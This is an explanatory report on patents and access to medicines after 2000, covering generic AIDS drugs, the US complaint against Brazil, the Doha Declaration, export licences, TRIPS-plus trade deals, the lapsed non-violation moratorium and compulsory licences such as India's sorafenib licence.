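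Most accounts treat an offer by Cipla, an Indian generic manufacturer, as the turning point. India did not yet grant product patents on drugs, so Cipla could make all three medicines in the AIDS combination, though three different companies held the patents in rich countries. In February 2001 it offered the combination for $350 a year, less than a dollar a day. MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001) gives that as the price for the charity and $600 as the price for governments, which is higher than people often remember. But any developing country could buy any quantity at the government price, and Cipla soon agreed to supply Nigeria's government at $350, according to The Pharma Letter's *Cipla to supply Nigeria with HIV AIDS drugs*.

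Five brand-name companies had been offering discounts since May 2000, but they negotiated with one country at a time and generally kept the prices secret. Senegal was paying between $1,008 and $1,821 a year when Cipla made its offer, according to an MSF statement carried by the news site Scoop. Soon after, Bristol-Myers Squibb cut the price of stavudine in Africa to $54 a year, which it described as below cost, compared with about $3,589 in the United States and Europe. HIV Treatment Bulletin's *Bristol-Myers Squibb offers to sell AIDS drugs in Africa at below cost* called it the first proposal of its kind from any drug maker.

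Cipla's February offer cannot explain the largest cut in brand prices, because the lowest published brand price was already down to about $1,000 by then. The companies had made that cut under public pressure and the threat of generic competition, since Brazil was producing its own copies and Cipla had quoted $800 the previous autumn. The February offer gave everyone a public price to compare with the confidential ones, and brand prices then fell further.

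Later studies credit generic competition, above all from India, but they mostly cover the years after the collapse. *A lifeline to treatment* (Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon, 2010) analysed 17,646 donor-funded purchases by 115 countries between 2003 and 2008 and found that Indian generics came to dominate the market. *Affordability of adult HIV/AIDS treatment in developing countries* (2016) found that the average price of a year's treatment fell from $464 in 2003 to under $137 in 2015. Generic prices fell by 69% and originator prices by 52%, and Indian firms made more than 94% of the generics. 't Hoen and colleagues give politics a larger part, arguing that campaigners and governments first had to clear the legal and diplomatic obstacles before generic firms could sell on a large scale.

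### The complaint against Brazil

Brazil was the first developing country to provide antiretrovirals widely through a national programme. At first it relied on local copies of drugs that had no patent there. Under pressure from rich countries, it had begun granting drug patents in 1996, nine years before TRIPS required it to, and the newer medicines soon took up most of the medicines budget. At one point, three patented drugs out of seventeen accounted for 75% of the programme's spending on medicines.

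Brazil's patent law let the government license a competitor if the patent owner had not manufactured the product in the country within three years. The United States regarded this as discrimination against imports, which Article 27 of TRIPS forbids. It filed a WTO complaint (DS199) in May 2000, the same month as Clinton's order on Africa. The WTO's *Minutes of the meeting* (2001) list the US request for a panel as an agenda item for 19 January 2001.

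The US complaint was narrower than campaigners made it sound. It did not challenge the separate article of Brazilian law that allowed compulsory licences in a public health crisis, or the provisions on patent abuse and failure to supply the market. Still, the threat to make a drug locally helped Brazil bargain over prices, and the timing made the case look like an attack on a successful AIDS programme. Celso Amorim, then Brazil's ambassador to the WTO, says in IP-Watch's *Brazilian Legend Celso Amorim Recounts Negotiation For TRIPS Flexibilities* that his government responded by requesting consultations on provisions in American patent law on university grants that also required local production.

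On 25 June 2001 the United States dropped the case. Its trade representative, Robert Zoellick, said in the statement reproduced in *U.S., Brazil Send HIV/AIDS Dispute to Consultative Mechanism* (2001) that litigation had not been constructive, especially since Brazil had never used the provision. Brazil kept its law and agreed to notify Washington before applying it, and the United States reserved its right to return to the WTO. Chakravarthi Raghavan, a journalist critical of the WTO, called the withdrawal a "(tactical) retreat" from a public relations disaster. Amorim does not know which consideration mattered most to the Americans. Brazil first overrode a patent on an AIDS drug in 2007.

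### The companies' case

The industry argued that patents pay for research. The manufacturers' association told the Pretoria court that if companies could not earn a reasonable return, the search for a solution to AIDS would end and the disease would stop only with "the funeral of the very last carrier of the virus". Joseph Papovich, a US trade official, raised a similar concern in July 1999, when he told Congress that the aim was to improve access without ["freezing the financial incentives"](S25) for new drugs.

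 Companies feared that low prices in Africa would lead to demands for the same prices in Europe and the United States.

TAC replied that the companies had recovered their costs many times over and had never answered its requests for the figures. It also showed that universities had discovered two important antiretrovirals with public money, stavudine at Yale and abacavir at Minnesota, and had then licensed them to drug companies. The better reply is that Africa accounted for only about 1% of world drug sales, so cheap copies there cost the companies little unless the copies or their low prices spread to rich countries. The research argument is much stronger for diseases that have no rich patients, but the patent system had produced few drugs for those anyway.

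The companies also argued that poverty, not patents, kept people from treatment. They said millions of South Africans could not afford medicine at any price, and the association estimated that well below 1% of the population was being treated in the private sector. TAC answered that the private and public sectors were connected, and a hospital nurse testified that public pharmacies sent patients out to buy drugs the pharmacies did not stock.

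The best evidence for the companies' view appeared in October 2001, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Amir Attaran of Harvard and Lee Gillespie-White of the International Intellectual Property Institute checked the patent status of 15 antiretrovirals in 53 African countries and found 172 patents out of a possible 795, or about 22%. Treatment was just as scarce in countries without patents, and they concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of foreign aid.

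Campaign groups, including Love's, objected that the average was misleading about the places that mattered. South Africa, with the most patients and a substantial drug industry, had patents on 13 of the 15. 't Hoen and colleagues object more broadly that, because most African countries import their medicines, a patent in a producing country such as India can cut off supplies to dozens of countries that have no patent of their own.

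Both sides were partly right. The absence of patents did not bring treatment to most of Africa when the drugs cost thousands of dollars and nobody was paying for them. Even at $350 a year, few African health ministries could have treated everyone in need. Treatment expanded after donors provided large sums through the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the American programme PEPFAR. But the price determined how many people the money could treat. Generics rose from 15% to 89% of PEPFAR's antiretroviral purchases between 2005 and 2008, saving it an estimated $323 million. Doubts about weak health systems proved excessive, since Brazil had already shown that patients could take the drugs safely with limited laboratory monitoring.

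### The anthrax scare

In October 2001, while governments were preparing for a WTO ministerial meeting in Doha, letters containing anthrax spores began to kill people in the United States. The German company Bayer held the patent on the standard treatment, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Canada's health ministry ordered about a million generic tablets from a Canadian firm, Apotex, without Bayer's consent, but backed down within days and agreed to buy from Bayer.

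The US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened to ask Congress for power to override the patent unless Bayer lowered its price. Bayer agreed to sell 100 million tablets at 95 cents each instead of $1.77. Thompson already had that power under the statute that had shaped Article 31 of TRIPS.

Neither the United States nor Canada issued a compulsory licence for the anthrax drug Cipro in the end, and the episode changed no law, but it weakened the American position at an awkward moment. The 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, while AIDS had killed millions in Africa, and the United States had bargained by threatening a compulsory licence after discouraging poorer governments from doing the same.

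### Why the campaign succeeded

Evidence of deaths was necessary but not enough to make governments act. American officials knew about the epidemic throughout their campaign against section 15C, and the executive order of 2000 put African deaths to that point at 11.5 million.

Embarrassment best explains the timing of the retreats. Washington changed course over South Africa while protesters were following Gore, more than a year before Cipla's offer, and the companies dropped their suit when the publicity was at its worst. The concessions were also fairly small. The companies lost little revenue in Africa, and the United States kept its legal position on Brazil.

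Generic firms prolonged the drug companies' embarrassment by making it harder to argue that AIDS drugs were expensive because they were expensive to make. Petersen (2001) reported in *Lifting the Curtain on the Real Costs of Making AIDS Drugs* that Cipla offered a version of GlaxoSmithKline's Combivir for $275 a year when the original cost $7,000. A credible supplier also meant that health ministries could respond to the moral demand for treatment by ordering generic drugs.

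The companies had started the lawsuit and no court decided it, but it gave protesters a date to organize around, created a public record and set a deadline for the companies to defend their claims under oath. Forman (2008) argues that the lawsuit and the outcry together changed how the world approached AIDS treatment in Africa, and that the language of human rights helped. That language had legal force in South Africa, whose constitution guaranteed access to health care, but not at the WTO.

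At the WTO, governments had to act together. African countries asked its TRIPS council to discuss access to medicines, and the council held a special session in June 2001, days before the United States dropped its case against Brazil. Brazil, India and others joined the African group in seeking a common statement on public health, which ministers adopted at Doha that November.

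## What did the Doha Declaration change, and did the change last?

On 14 November 2001, in Doha, Qatar, WTO ministers adopted the Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health. It has seven short paragraphs, and developing countries had asked for much more. *The Doha Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health* (Syam, Munoz and colleagues, 2021), a brief for the South Centre, an organisation of developing-country governments based in Geneva, lists their proposals. These countries wanted ministers to declare that nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent" governments from protecting public health, and to ban both trade sanctions that discouraged the use of flexibilities and non-violation complaints against health measures. They also proposed letting governments disclose or use, in the public interest, information held by their own authorities or by the patent owner.

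Ministers left out both bans and the rule on information, and they softened the opening sentence. The United States also had to compromise. It had wanted the Declaration to cover only AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, but it accepted a text that applies to any disease, despite strong opposition from its drug industry.

### What ministers agreed

In paragraph 4, ministers agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" governments from acting to protect public health, and that members "can and should" interpret it in a way that supports this right and promotes "access to medicines for all". The developing countries' wording, "shall prevent", would have looked like an exception that a government could plead after breaking another rule, whereas "does not and should not" is closer to stating what the existing rules already mean. Ministers also repeated their commitment to TRIPS and reaffirmed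 the right to use "to the full" the provisions that give governments flexibility. According to the South Centre's *Interpretation of TRIPS Flexibilities* (2021), this was the first time the WTO had used the term "flexibility" in that sense.

Paragraph 5 has four parts. Under 5(a), anyone interpreting a provision of TRIPS must read it in the light of the agreement's purpose, "as expressed, in particular, in its objectives and principles". The objectives and principles are in Articles 7 and 8, the general articles on public welfare.

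Paragraph 5(b) confirmed that each member has the right to grant compulsory licences and "the freedom to ..." for them, as Article 31 already allowed. Syam and colleagues report that governments have since relied on a wider range of grounds, including national security, the public interest and the absence of a drug from the local market.

Under paragraph 5(c), each member decides for itself what counts as a national emergency or other circumstance of extreme urgency, and ministers accepted that epidemics can qualify. In an emergency, a government can skip negotiations with the patent owner. Syam and colleagues say that, in a dispute, the complaining country would have to prove that there was no emergency.

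Paragraph 5(d) leaves members free to set their own rules on parallel imports "without challenge", as long as they don't discriminate between nationalities. American officials had pressed South Africa on this point.

In Paragraph 7, ministers agreed that the least-developed countries did not have to protect or enforce drug patents until 1 January 2016, ten years later than TRIPS had allowed. The exemption also covers the section of TRIPS on undisclosed information, but only for medicines. This is the Declaration's only direct relief from trade secret rules. The TRIPS Council later extended the exemption to 2033 and gave the same countries until July 2034 to apply most of TRIPS in any field. A country loses both exemptions when it leaves the least-developed category.

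### New law or existing rights?

The developing countries' own argument implied that the Declaration only confirmed rights they already had. In June 2001 they told the TRIPS Council in a joint paper, *Trips and Public health* (2001), that the TRIPS agreement already allowed governments to carry out public health policies. Syam and colleagues likewise see reaffirming these powers as the Declaration's main contribution.

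The American drug industry fought the declaration, which it would hardly have done if the text changed nothing. Before Doha, governments had held back mostly because they feared sanctions or a lawsuit over rules whose meaning was open to argument. The declaration made it much harder to argue for a narrow reading of those rules. The extra time for the poorest countries was also a real concession, though the TRIPS Council had to put it into effect.

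The Declaration's legal force was less clear. The WTO has formal procedures for amending its agreements and for adopting binding interpretations, but ministers used neither. A WTO panel had to consider the question in a dispute over tobacco packaging. Australia requires companies to sell cigarettes in plain packs without logos, and Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained that this violated Article 20 of TRIPS, which bars governments from "unjustifiably" burdening the use of a trademark with special requirements.

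In June 2018 the panel ruled for Australia. KEI's *WTO panel finds 2001 Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement* reproduces the passages on Doha. (KEI, Knowledge Ecology International, is an advocacy group that grew out of Love's Consumer Project on Technology.) The panel relied on the Vienna Convention, the treaty on how to interpret treaties, which requires interpreters to consider any later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means. In the panel's view, paragraph 5(a) could count as such a "subsequent agreement" because all WTO members had adopted it by consensus, at the highest level, after TRIPS came into force. Because 5(a) covers "each provision" of TRIPS, it applied to trademarks as well as patents. The panel took this to confirm that Articles 7 and 8 were important context for deciding what "unjustifiably" meant.

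Honduras appealed, arguing that the Declaration was about medicines and patents. Australia replied that the Declaration's legal status was "ultimately beside the point", because Article 8 alone showed that governments could protect public health. The United States, a third party, urged the Appellate Body not to decide the Declaration's legal status. In June 2020 the Appellate Body upheld the ruling for Australia "regardless of the legal status of the Doha Declaration", noting that the panel had reached its view of Articles 7 and 8 before turning to Doha. KEI's *While a major victory for Australia and public health* (2020) called leaving the question open "somewhat disappointing", though better than a finding that the Declaration had no legal status.

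One panel has treated part of the Declaration as an agreement on interpretation, and no higher ruling has confirmed or rejected that. The panel's finding was narrower than KEI and Syam et al. suggest. It covered only paragraph 5(a), a general rule for reading TRIPS, and not countries' freedom to choose the grounds for compulsory licences or to define an emergency. Still, the same ministers adopted the whole text by the same consensus, so it is hard to see why a future panel would treat the other parts differently.

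### Licences for export

Article 31(f) required manufacturers working under a compulsory licence to sell mainly in their own market, which made it hard for countries without drug factories to import from them. In Paragraph 6, ministers told the TRIPS Council to find an "expeditious solution" by the end of 2002.

African and other developing countries proposed either amending Article 31(f) or interpreting Article 30, on limited exceptions, to allow production for export without the patent owner's consent. The World Health Organization (WHO) preferred using Article 30, arguing that people in countries without factories should face no greater procedural hurdles than people elsewhere. The European Communities were open to either approach, with safeguards. The United States wanted only a temporary waiver with many conditions, and tried again to restrict it to major epidemics.

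The TRIPS Council missed its deadline. On 30 August 2003 the WTO's General Council, which acts for ministers between conferences, adopted a waiver of Article 31(f). The waiver was not restricted to particular diseases, but using it required a long procedure. In December 2005 members agreed to make it permanent as Article 31bis, which took effect in 2017. By late 2021, 133 members had accepted the amendment, and the waiver still covered the other 31.

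A country that wants to import under this system notifies the TRIPS Council of the drug and the quantity it needs. Unless it is a least-developed country, it must also declare that it lacks the capacity to make the drug. The manufacturer asks the patent owner for a voluntary licence and, if that fails, applies to its own government for a compulsory one. The compulsory licence covers only the stated quantity and destination. The manufacturer must give the drugs distinctive labels and packaging and publish details of each shipment. The importing country may not re-export them, except within a regional trade group in which at least half the members are least-developed countries. If more patients need the drug than expected, the process starts again.

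### Apotex and Rwanda

Only one country has completed a purchase under the waiver. In May 2004 Canada passed a law to implement it, which came into force a year later as Canada's Access to Medicines Regime. At the request of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the Canadian generic company Apotex developed Apo-TriAvir, a single tablet combining the AIDS drugs zidovudine, lamivudine and nevirapine. Apotex submitted it to Canada's health regulator in December 2005 and had approval by July 2006. No country came forward to import the drug, and MSF eventually gave up its plan to place an order.

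Rwanda ended the impasse after the Clinton Foundation, an American charity, intervened. On 13 July 2007 Apotex asked GlaxoSmithKline, Boehringer Ingelheim and Shire BioChem for voluntary licences. Six days later Rwanda notified the WTO that it intended to import 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year at two tablets a day. Apotex received no voluntary licence, so it applied for a compulsory one on 4 September, and Canada's Commissioner of Patents granted it on 19 September.

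Apotex still had no order when Rwanda opened a public tender in October 2007. It bid 19.5 US cents a tablet, or less than $150 for a year's treatment, against $176 for the cheapest generic with a published price. In May 2008 it announced that it had won. It made the tablets over the summer and sent the first 6,785,000 in September 2008, more than five years after the waiver, and another 7,628,000 in September 2009. The total of about 14.4 million, some 1.2 million fewer than the licence allowed, was enough to treat just under 20,000 people for a year.

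Canada's government thought its regime had worked well. In an October 2010 statement, reproduced in KEI's *Canada's Intervention to TRIPS Council*, it pointed out that licensing had taken just over two months. The rest of the time had gone to developing the drug, waiting for a country to request it, and Rwanda's tender. Richard Elliott of the Canadian HIV/AIDS Legal Network had already answered much of this in *Delivery past due* (2008), which argued that the rules themselves made countries reluctant to ask. Under the Canadian law, a manufacturer had to tell the patent owner which country wanted the drug at least 30 days before it could get a licence. This exposed the country to pressure from the company, and perhaps from Washington, before it knew whether it would receive anything. Weber and Mills (2010), in *A one-time-only combination*, saw the same danger in the public notice that the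 WTO requires.

The dates support Canada's account of the licence and of the tender, which Rwanda itself required. They do not explain why no country came forward for a year. Elliott called fear of retaliation only a likely factor, though American treatment of South Africa had given governments reason for it. Canada also created some obstacles that the waiver did not require. Its law covered only listed drugs, capped each licence at two years, and required Canadian safety approval even for products the WHO had approved.

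Apotex supplied the drug without profit and said it would not do so again under the same rules. In *Canadian-made life-saving HIV/AIDS drug heading to Africa* (2008), the company complained that the process was too complex and that companies had to repeat it for every request. Syam and colleagues point out that the patent owner could also undercut a supplier at any time by lowering its price or giving the drug away.

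In early 2010, Argentina, Canada, the EU, Switzerland and the United States argued at the TRIPS Council that rare use of the system did not prove it unworkable, because countries had other ways to obtain medicines (IP-Watch, *Efficacy of TRIPS Public Health Amendment in Question at WTO*, 2010). That was a fair point about AIDS drugs, since Indian firms could supply most of the older ones without a licence, but it was less convincing for newly patented products. In 2021 Bolivia notified the WTO that it wanted to import COVID-19 vaccines under the system. A Canadian company wanted to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for Bolivia, but by that November the Canadian government had not allowed it to.

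In June 2022 ministers adopted a separate decision to make licensing of COVID-19 vaccines easier. At the TRIPS Council's November 2026 meeting, some members still called it late and limited in scope, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026).

### Stricter promises in other agreements

TRIPS sets minimum standards, so a government can promise stricter ones in another treaty. Lawyers call these promises TRIPS-plus. The Doha Declaration offers little defense against them, because ministers agreed only on how to read TRIPS, and a bilateral agreement is a separate commitment. Under the non-discrimination rule in Article 4 of TRIPS, a country that strengthens intellectual property protection for American companies in a bilateral agreement must generally do the same for companies from every other WTO member.

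Some American free trade agreements require longer patents to make up for delays in approving a drug. Some also require patent linkage, which ties a generic's marketing approval to the patent status of the original. Others extend data exclusivity, a period in which a drug regulator may not rely on one company's trial data to approve a competitor's copy. Terms like these can defeat a compulsory licence without mentioning it, because a generic manufacturer may have the government's permission to use the patent and still be unable to get its product approved for sale.

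Syam and colleagues also find such terms outside US agreements, in the EU's agreement with Peru and Colombia, in agreements made by Switzerland and its partners, and in the conditions on which Jordan and Cambodia joined the WTO. Newer agreements tend to add enforcement rules, which can apply to lawful generics as well as counterfeits. A Kenyan court struck down a national anti-counterfeiting law because it did not clearly distinguish the two.

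Some treaties refer to the Doha Declaration. Article 20.3 of the EU's agreement with Canada requires the parties to interpret and implement its intellectual property chapter consistently with the Declaration. That should help a government when a term is ambiguous, but it is unlikely to override an explicit promise, such as eight years of data exclusivity.

The United States also kept its Special 301 watch lists after Doha. It listed Chile for lacking the kind of patent linkage Washington wanted, although, according to Syam and colleagues, Chile had met its obligations under the two countries' free trade agreement. They note that in the 2021 Special 301 report, the United States for the first time did not question any country's provisions on compulsory licences.

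Pressure from abroad only partly explains why governments made limited use of the Declaration. A country has to write the flexibilities into its own law before it can use them, and many have not done so. A survey by the South Centre and the WHO found that only 33 developing and least-developed countries had adopted a rule allowing parallel imports from anywhere in the world.

Since October 2025 the United States has sought concessions on medicines through its Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, bilateral deals in which it lowers a threatened tariff. Indonesia signed one on 19 February 2026, after Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala and Malaysia. In return for a tariff of 19% instead of 32%, Indonesia promised to "expeditiously take steps to fully resolve" complaints in the Special 301 report. Argentina made the same promise in its deal. According to Public Citizen's *Deals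 Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* (2026), the Indonesian deal seeks to impose data exclusivity and attacks the country's right to use compulsory licences. The deal also restricts official reviews of software source code.

Public Citizen campaigns against these deals, and a promise to "resolve" a complaint leaves some room to argue about what would resolve it. But the change in legal form is significant. A Special 301 complaint used to be only Washington's opinion of another country's law, backed by a threat. In these deals, the other government has promised to act on it. Clinton's 2000 order barred American officials from seeking this kind of concession, but only for HIV drugs in sub-Saharan Africa.

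The future of the deals is uncertain. Just after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the deals were based on. The Trump administration said it would rebuild the tariffs on other legal grounds and regarded the deals as separate. Indonesia's government initially chose to wait and see.

### Complaints without a violation

A non-violation complaint challenges a lawful measure that has taken away a benefit the complainant expected from an agreement. A situation complaint is broader and need not identify any measure.

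Colombia explained to the General Council in December 2025 why this worried it. Even if a country fully respected a drug patent, the patent owner's government could claim that controlling the drug's price had destroyed the patent's expected value. Colombia gave the example of an unnamed "economically advanced country" that had cut the monthly cost of insulin from $400 to $35.

Article 64 of TRIPS barred both kinds of complaint for five years, until the end of 1999. In the meantime, the TRIPS Council was to examine their "scope and modalities" (how far and in what way they should apply) and make recommendations to ministers. Ministers could approve those recommendations or extend the five-year period only by consensus. The council never agreed on any recommendations. At Doha in 2001, in a decision separate from the health declaration, ministers agreed not to initiate such complaints while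 the work continued, and later conferences renewed the promise. Law professor Daniel Gervais, in The IPKat's *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, calls it "the most reliably renewed instrument in the WTO system". Ministers last renewed it in March 2024, and it lapsed on 30 March 2026, when their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, closed without a decision.

The South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues that the complaints are still barred. Article 64 requires ministers to first reach a consensus on scope and modalities, and the paper views the moratorium as a political promise whose lapse cannot replace that decision. It adds that the negotiators of 1994 had not agreed that such complaints should apply to TRIPS. GATT members had exchanged specific tariff cuts, so a government could say what trade it expected to gain. TRIPS sets general minimum standards, and members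 still disagree about what a "benefit" under it would be. Most members, including Australia, Canada, the EU and Japan, have long considered these complaints unsuitable for TRIPS.

The United States and Switzerland disagree. Article 64 applies the WTO's ordinary dispute rules to TRIPS, including those on non-violation complaints, except where it specifically provides otherwise. The two countries see the five-year bar as temporarily suspending a right that members already had, which revived when members did not extend the bar. In their view, panels could then work out the details case by case.

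The wording favours the American view. There would be little point in requiring a consensus to extend the five-year period if the bar continued without an extension. What most members have said since 1999 gives the South Centre's view more support, but the regular renewals weaken that support because they suggest that many governments did not trust the bar to hold by itself. The South Centre accepts that a panel might admit a complaint. With no working Appellate Body, nobody could correct the panel's reasoning, though the losing government could still stall the case.

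A non-violation complaint against drug price controls would be difficult to win. IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* describes an earlier dispute over photographic film, in which a WTO panel required the complainant to show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when the parties made their agreement. Almost every country controls drug prices in some way, so a patent owner's government could hardly claim that it had not anticipated such controls. The United States had also not filed a WTO complaint of any kind since 2019, although its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had recently spoken in favor of non-violation complaints.

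The South Centre is more concerned about threats of legal action than about rulings. A country with few trade lawyers might drop a lawful health measure, or accept TRIPS-plus terms, to avoid a case it would probably win.

Restoring the moratorium has proved difficult because the United States tied it to another WTO moratorium, on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which lapsed at the same conference. *Broad support for Bangladesh, Colombia, India on TRIPS NVSC issue* (Kanth, 2026) reported that several countries backed the three at the TRIPS Council on 24 April in arguing that the complaints did not apply. At the General Council in May, India said it could accept four more years of both moratoriums, according to the Third World Network, but members did not reach a consensus on electronic transmissions. The American delegation then declared, in a statement published by the USTR, that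 the TRIPS moratorium would "not be resurrected" and that members could bring complaints. The General Council's October meeting ended without any decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, and the WTO's summary of the November TRIPS Council records none on the moratorium.

The lapse also matters outside medicine. *The TRIPS NVC Moratorium Lapsed. That’s the Real Story* warns that copyright owners could press their governments to challenge the exceptions that let AI companies train models on protected works. TRIPS also protects trade secrets, so a government could in principle bring the same kind of complaint against a lawful rule giving regulators access to a foreign company's AI system.

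## When have compulsory licences worked, and when have they failed?

Researchers' counts of how often governments have used, or come close to using, the licensing power that Doha confirmed range from 24 to 149. Health ministries also want to know whether patients got the drug and what it cost, which a count of licences only partly shows.

### Counting the licences

Beall and Kuhn (2012), in *Trends in Compulsory Licensing of Pharmaceuticals Since the Doha Declaration*, identified 24 episodes between January 1995 and June 2011 in which public officials in a WTO member country actively supported a compulsory licence. Half ended in a compulsory licence, and most of the others in a discount or a voluntary licence. They found no activity before 2001, a burst between 2003 and 2005, and then a decline. Most of the 17 countries involved were middle-income ones such as Brazil and Thailand, and Beall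 and Kuhn concluded that compulsory licences had little direct relevance to poor countries. They relied on news reports because official records tend to miss cases that stopped short of a licence. Their search produced 999 reports and 34 possible episodes, six of which they excluded because they were demands by campaign groups that no government took up.

*Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* (‘t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018) draws on unpublished letters kept by the agencies that buy medicines for governments. Generic suppliers shipping patented AIDS drugs wanted these letters from the buyer's government to show that the purchase was legal. The paper identifies 176 instances in 89 countries between 2001 and 2016 in which a government used, or might have used, a legal route around a patent. Of these, 100 were compulsory licences, about half of them for the government's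 own use, and 81 of the 100 took effect. Most were part of routine purchasing and attracted little publicity. In another 26 cases the government told the supplier that no relevant patent existed. This was wrong in 22 of them.

The newest tally, in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* (Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues, 2026), extends the same database to 2024 and lists 149 licence cases. Governments issued a licence in 91, did not in 49, and had yet to decide in nine. A government that issues a licence does not always go on to buy anything under it.

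The totals differ mainly because the sources differ. A newspaper has little reason to report that a ministry signed a standard letter for a shipment of AIDS drugs. The counting rules also differ. Beall and Kuhn treated several drugs as a single episode when they were hard to separate, while the database includes requests from companies and patient groups even if the government never replied. *Importance of the intellectual property system in attempting compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals*, a 2019 analysis of 139 countries, found that 24 had attempted a licence between 1995 and 2014, but it left out cases in Mongolia, Pakistan, Papua New Guinea and the Philippines because the evidence was not public.

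't Hoen has long campaigned for wider use of these powers and was the first head of the Medicines Patent Pool, so she has an interest in showing that they are ordinary. But the letters are better evidence of what governments did than a lack of news coverage. The smaller count is still useful as a list of the cases that drew public attention and, often, retaliation.

Governments have become less likely to issue a compulsory licence once a case begins. They issued licences in about 70% of the cases that began between 2001 and 2016. Of the 36 that began later, a third have led to licences, though a quarter are still pending. Rich countries accounted for 15% of cases in the decade to 2014 and 54% in the following decade, when most cases concerned cancer, rare diseases or Covid-19 rather than HIV.

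*The Effects of Compulsory Licensing* (Martin‐Bassols, Serra‐Burriel and Vokinger, 2026) compared sales and list prices of HIV drugs in 11 countries that had licensed them and 61 that had not. After a licence, sales rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much such figures normally vary, and prices fell by about as much. Thailand issued 20 of the 39 licences and accounted for much of the result. Elsewhere the rise in sales was half as large and could have been due to chance. The data exclude government tenders and donor programmes, through which many poorer countries buy HIV drugs, so the true effect may be larger. Governments also tend to issue licences when negotiations have broken down or budgets are strained, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the licence from the effect of those circumstances.

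### Sorafenib in India

India's first compulsory licence under its post-TRIPS law is unusually well documented because Bayer, the patent owner, fought it through the courts. In 2008 the patent office granted Bayer a patent on sorafenib, which slows advanced kidney and liver cancers. Bayer charged 280,428 rupees for a month's treatment, or $5,608 according to BioCentury's *India grants compulsory license for Nexavar*.

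In December 2010 Natco, an Indian generic manufacturer, asked Bayer for a licence to sell the drug at under 10,000 rupees a month. Bayer refused within three weeks. Indian law lets anyone apply for a compulsory licence once three years have passed since the patent was granted, if they have first tried to get a voluntary one. Natco applied in July 2011, proposing a price of 8,800 rupees a month, about 3% of Bayer's.

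The Controller of Patents granted the licence in March 2012. Natco had to make the drug in India, supply it free to at least 600 needy patients a year, and pay Bayer 6% of its net sales. An appeal board raised the royalty to 7% in 2013, or 616 rupees on a month's treatment.

The law allows such a licence on any one of three grounds. The Controller found that all three applied, and the Bombay High Court saw no reason to interfere (Justice Sanklecha, 2014, *Bayer Corporation vs Union Of India*).

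One ground for a compulsory licence is that the patent owner has not met the public's reasonable requirements. Bayer's own medical director estimated that 8,842 Indian patients needed sorafenib, but Bayer supplied only about 200 in 2011. Bayer wanted the court to count sales by Cipla, which was selling a copy without permission. But Bayer was suing Cipla and could have stopped those sales at any time, and supply fell far short even with them included. The court held that an adequate supply of a medicine means enough for every patient.

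The second ground is that the public cannot get the drug at a reasonably affordable price. The patent office has no power to investigate prices, so it compared the two on offer. Such a comparison usually favours a company that has not paid for the research. Bayer argued that the price had to cover its research, including the drugs that failed, but it objected to producing its balance sheets. It also never disclosed how much the American government had reimbursed it under a scheme for rare-disease drugs, and the court held this against it. Bayer also pointed to an assistance scheme under which selected patients paid for three days' tablets and got the rest of the month free, which still came to about three times Natco's price. The court regarded the scheme as charity because Bayer decided who qualified.

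The third ground is that the owner has not "worked" the patent in India. The Controller took this to mean manufacturing there. The appeal board and the court held instead that imports could be enough if the owner showed why it could not manufacture locally. Bayer had factories in India and gave no convincing reason. Their reading makes it harder to argue that the law discriminates against imports, which was the American complaint against Brazil.

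The United States responded to the licence with a special review of India's intellectual property rules. Indian officials have used the power sparingly since, though judges still cite it. In September 2026, in a case about breast cancer drugs, the Kerala High Court held that the central government could use a patent to make an overpriced medicine itself and sell it non-commercially, but left the government to decide whether to do so (Jennath, 2026, *Centre Can Invoke S.100 Patents Act To Make Exorbitantly Priced Patented Drugs*).

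Natco needed nothing from Bayer except permission. Sorafenib is a small molecule that Indian chemists could already make, as Cipla had shown.

### Brazil, Thailand and Colombia

Brazil had been winning discounts since 2001 by threatening to issue compulsory licences. In May 2007 it issued one for efavirenz. Merck was charging about $1.59 a day and had offered a 30% discount, while Indian generics cost about 45 cents. Brazil imported the Indian drug, paid Merck a royalty of 1.5%, and told a state laboratory to prepare its own version. That took until 2009 because Brazilian chemists had to work out the manufacturing process themselves, and Brazil relied on imports in the meantime.

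Thailand had licensed efavirenz six months before Brazil. It later licensed another HIV drug, a heart drug and, in 2008, several cancer drugs. Buying generic versions of three of the cancer drugs from India saved more than $140 million over five years, according to *Financing Strategies to Facilitate Access to High-Cost Anticancer Drugs*. Other studies estimated that the licences would let more patients get treatment and reduce national health spending, but the systematic review *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* classes these estimates as forecasts.

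Abbott, which owned the second HIV drug, quickly retaliated by withdrawing its applications to sell new medicines in Thailand, including a version of that drug that did not need refrigeration. The United States moved Thailand to its priority watch list. Thailand kept its licences and in 2010 renewed those for the HIV and heart drugs. But 't Hoen and colleagues think that the harsh American and European reactions to Brazil, Thailand and India discouraged other countries, which would help explain why new cases fell off after 2008.

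In 2016, Colombia considered issuing a compulsory licence for imatinib, a leukaemia drug owned by the Swiss company Novartis. Switzerland and the United States objected, and American officials threatened to withdraw funding for Colombia's peace process. Colombia imposed a lower price instead of issuing a licence.

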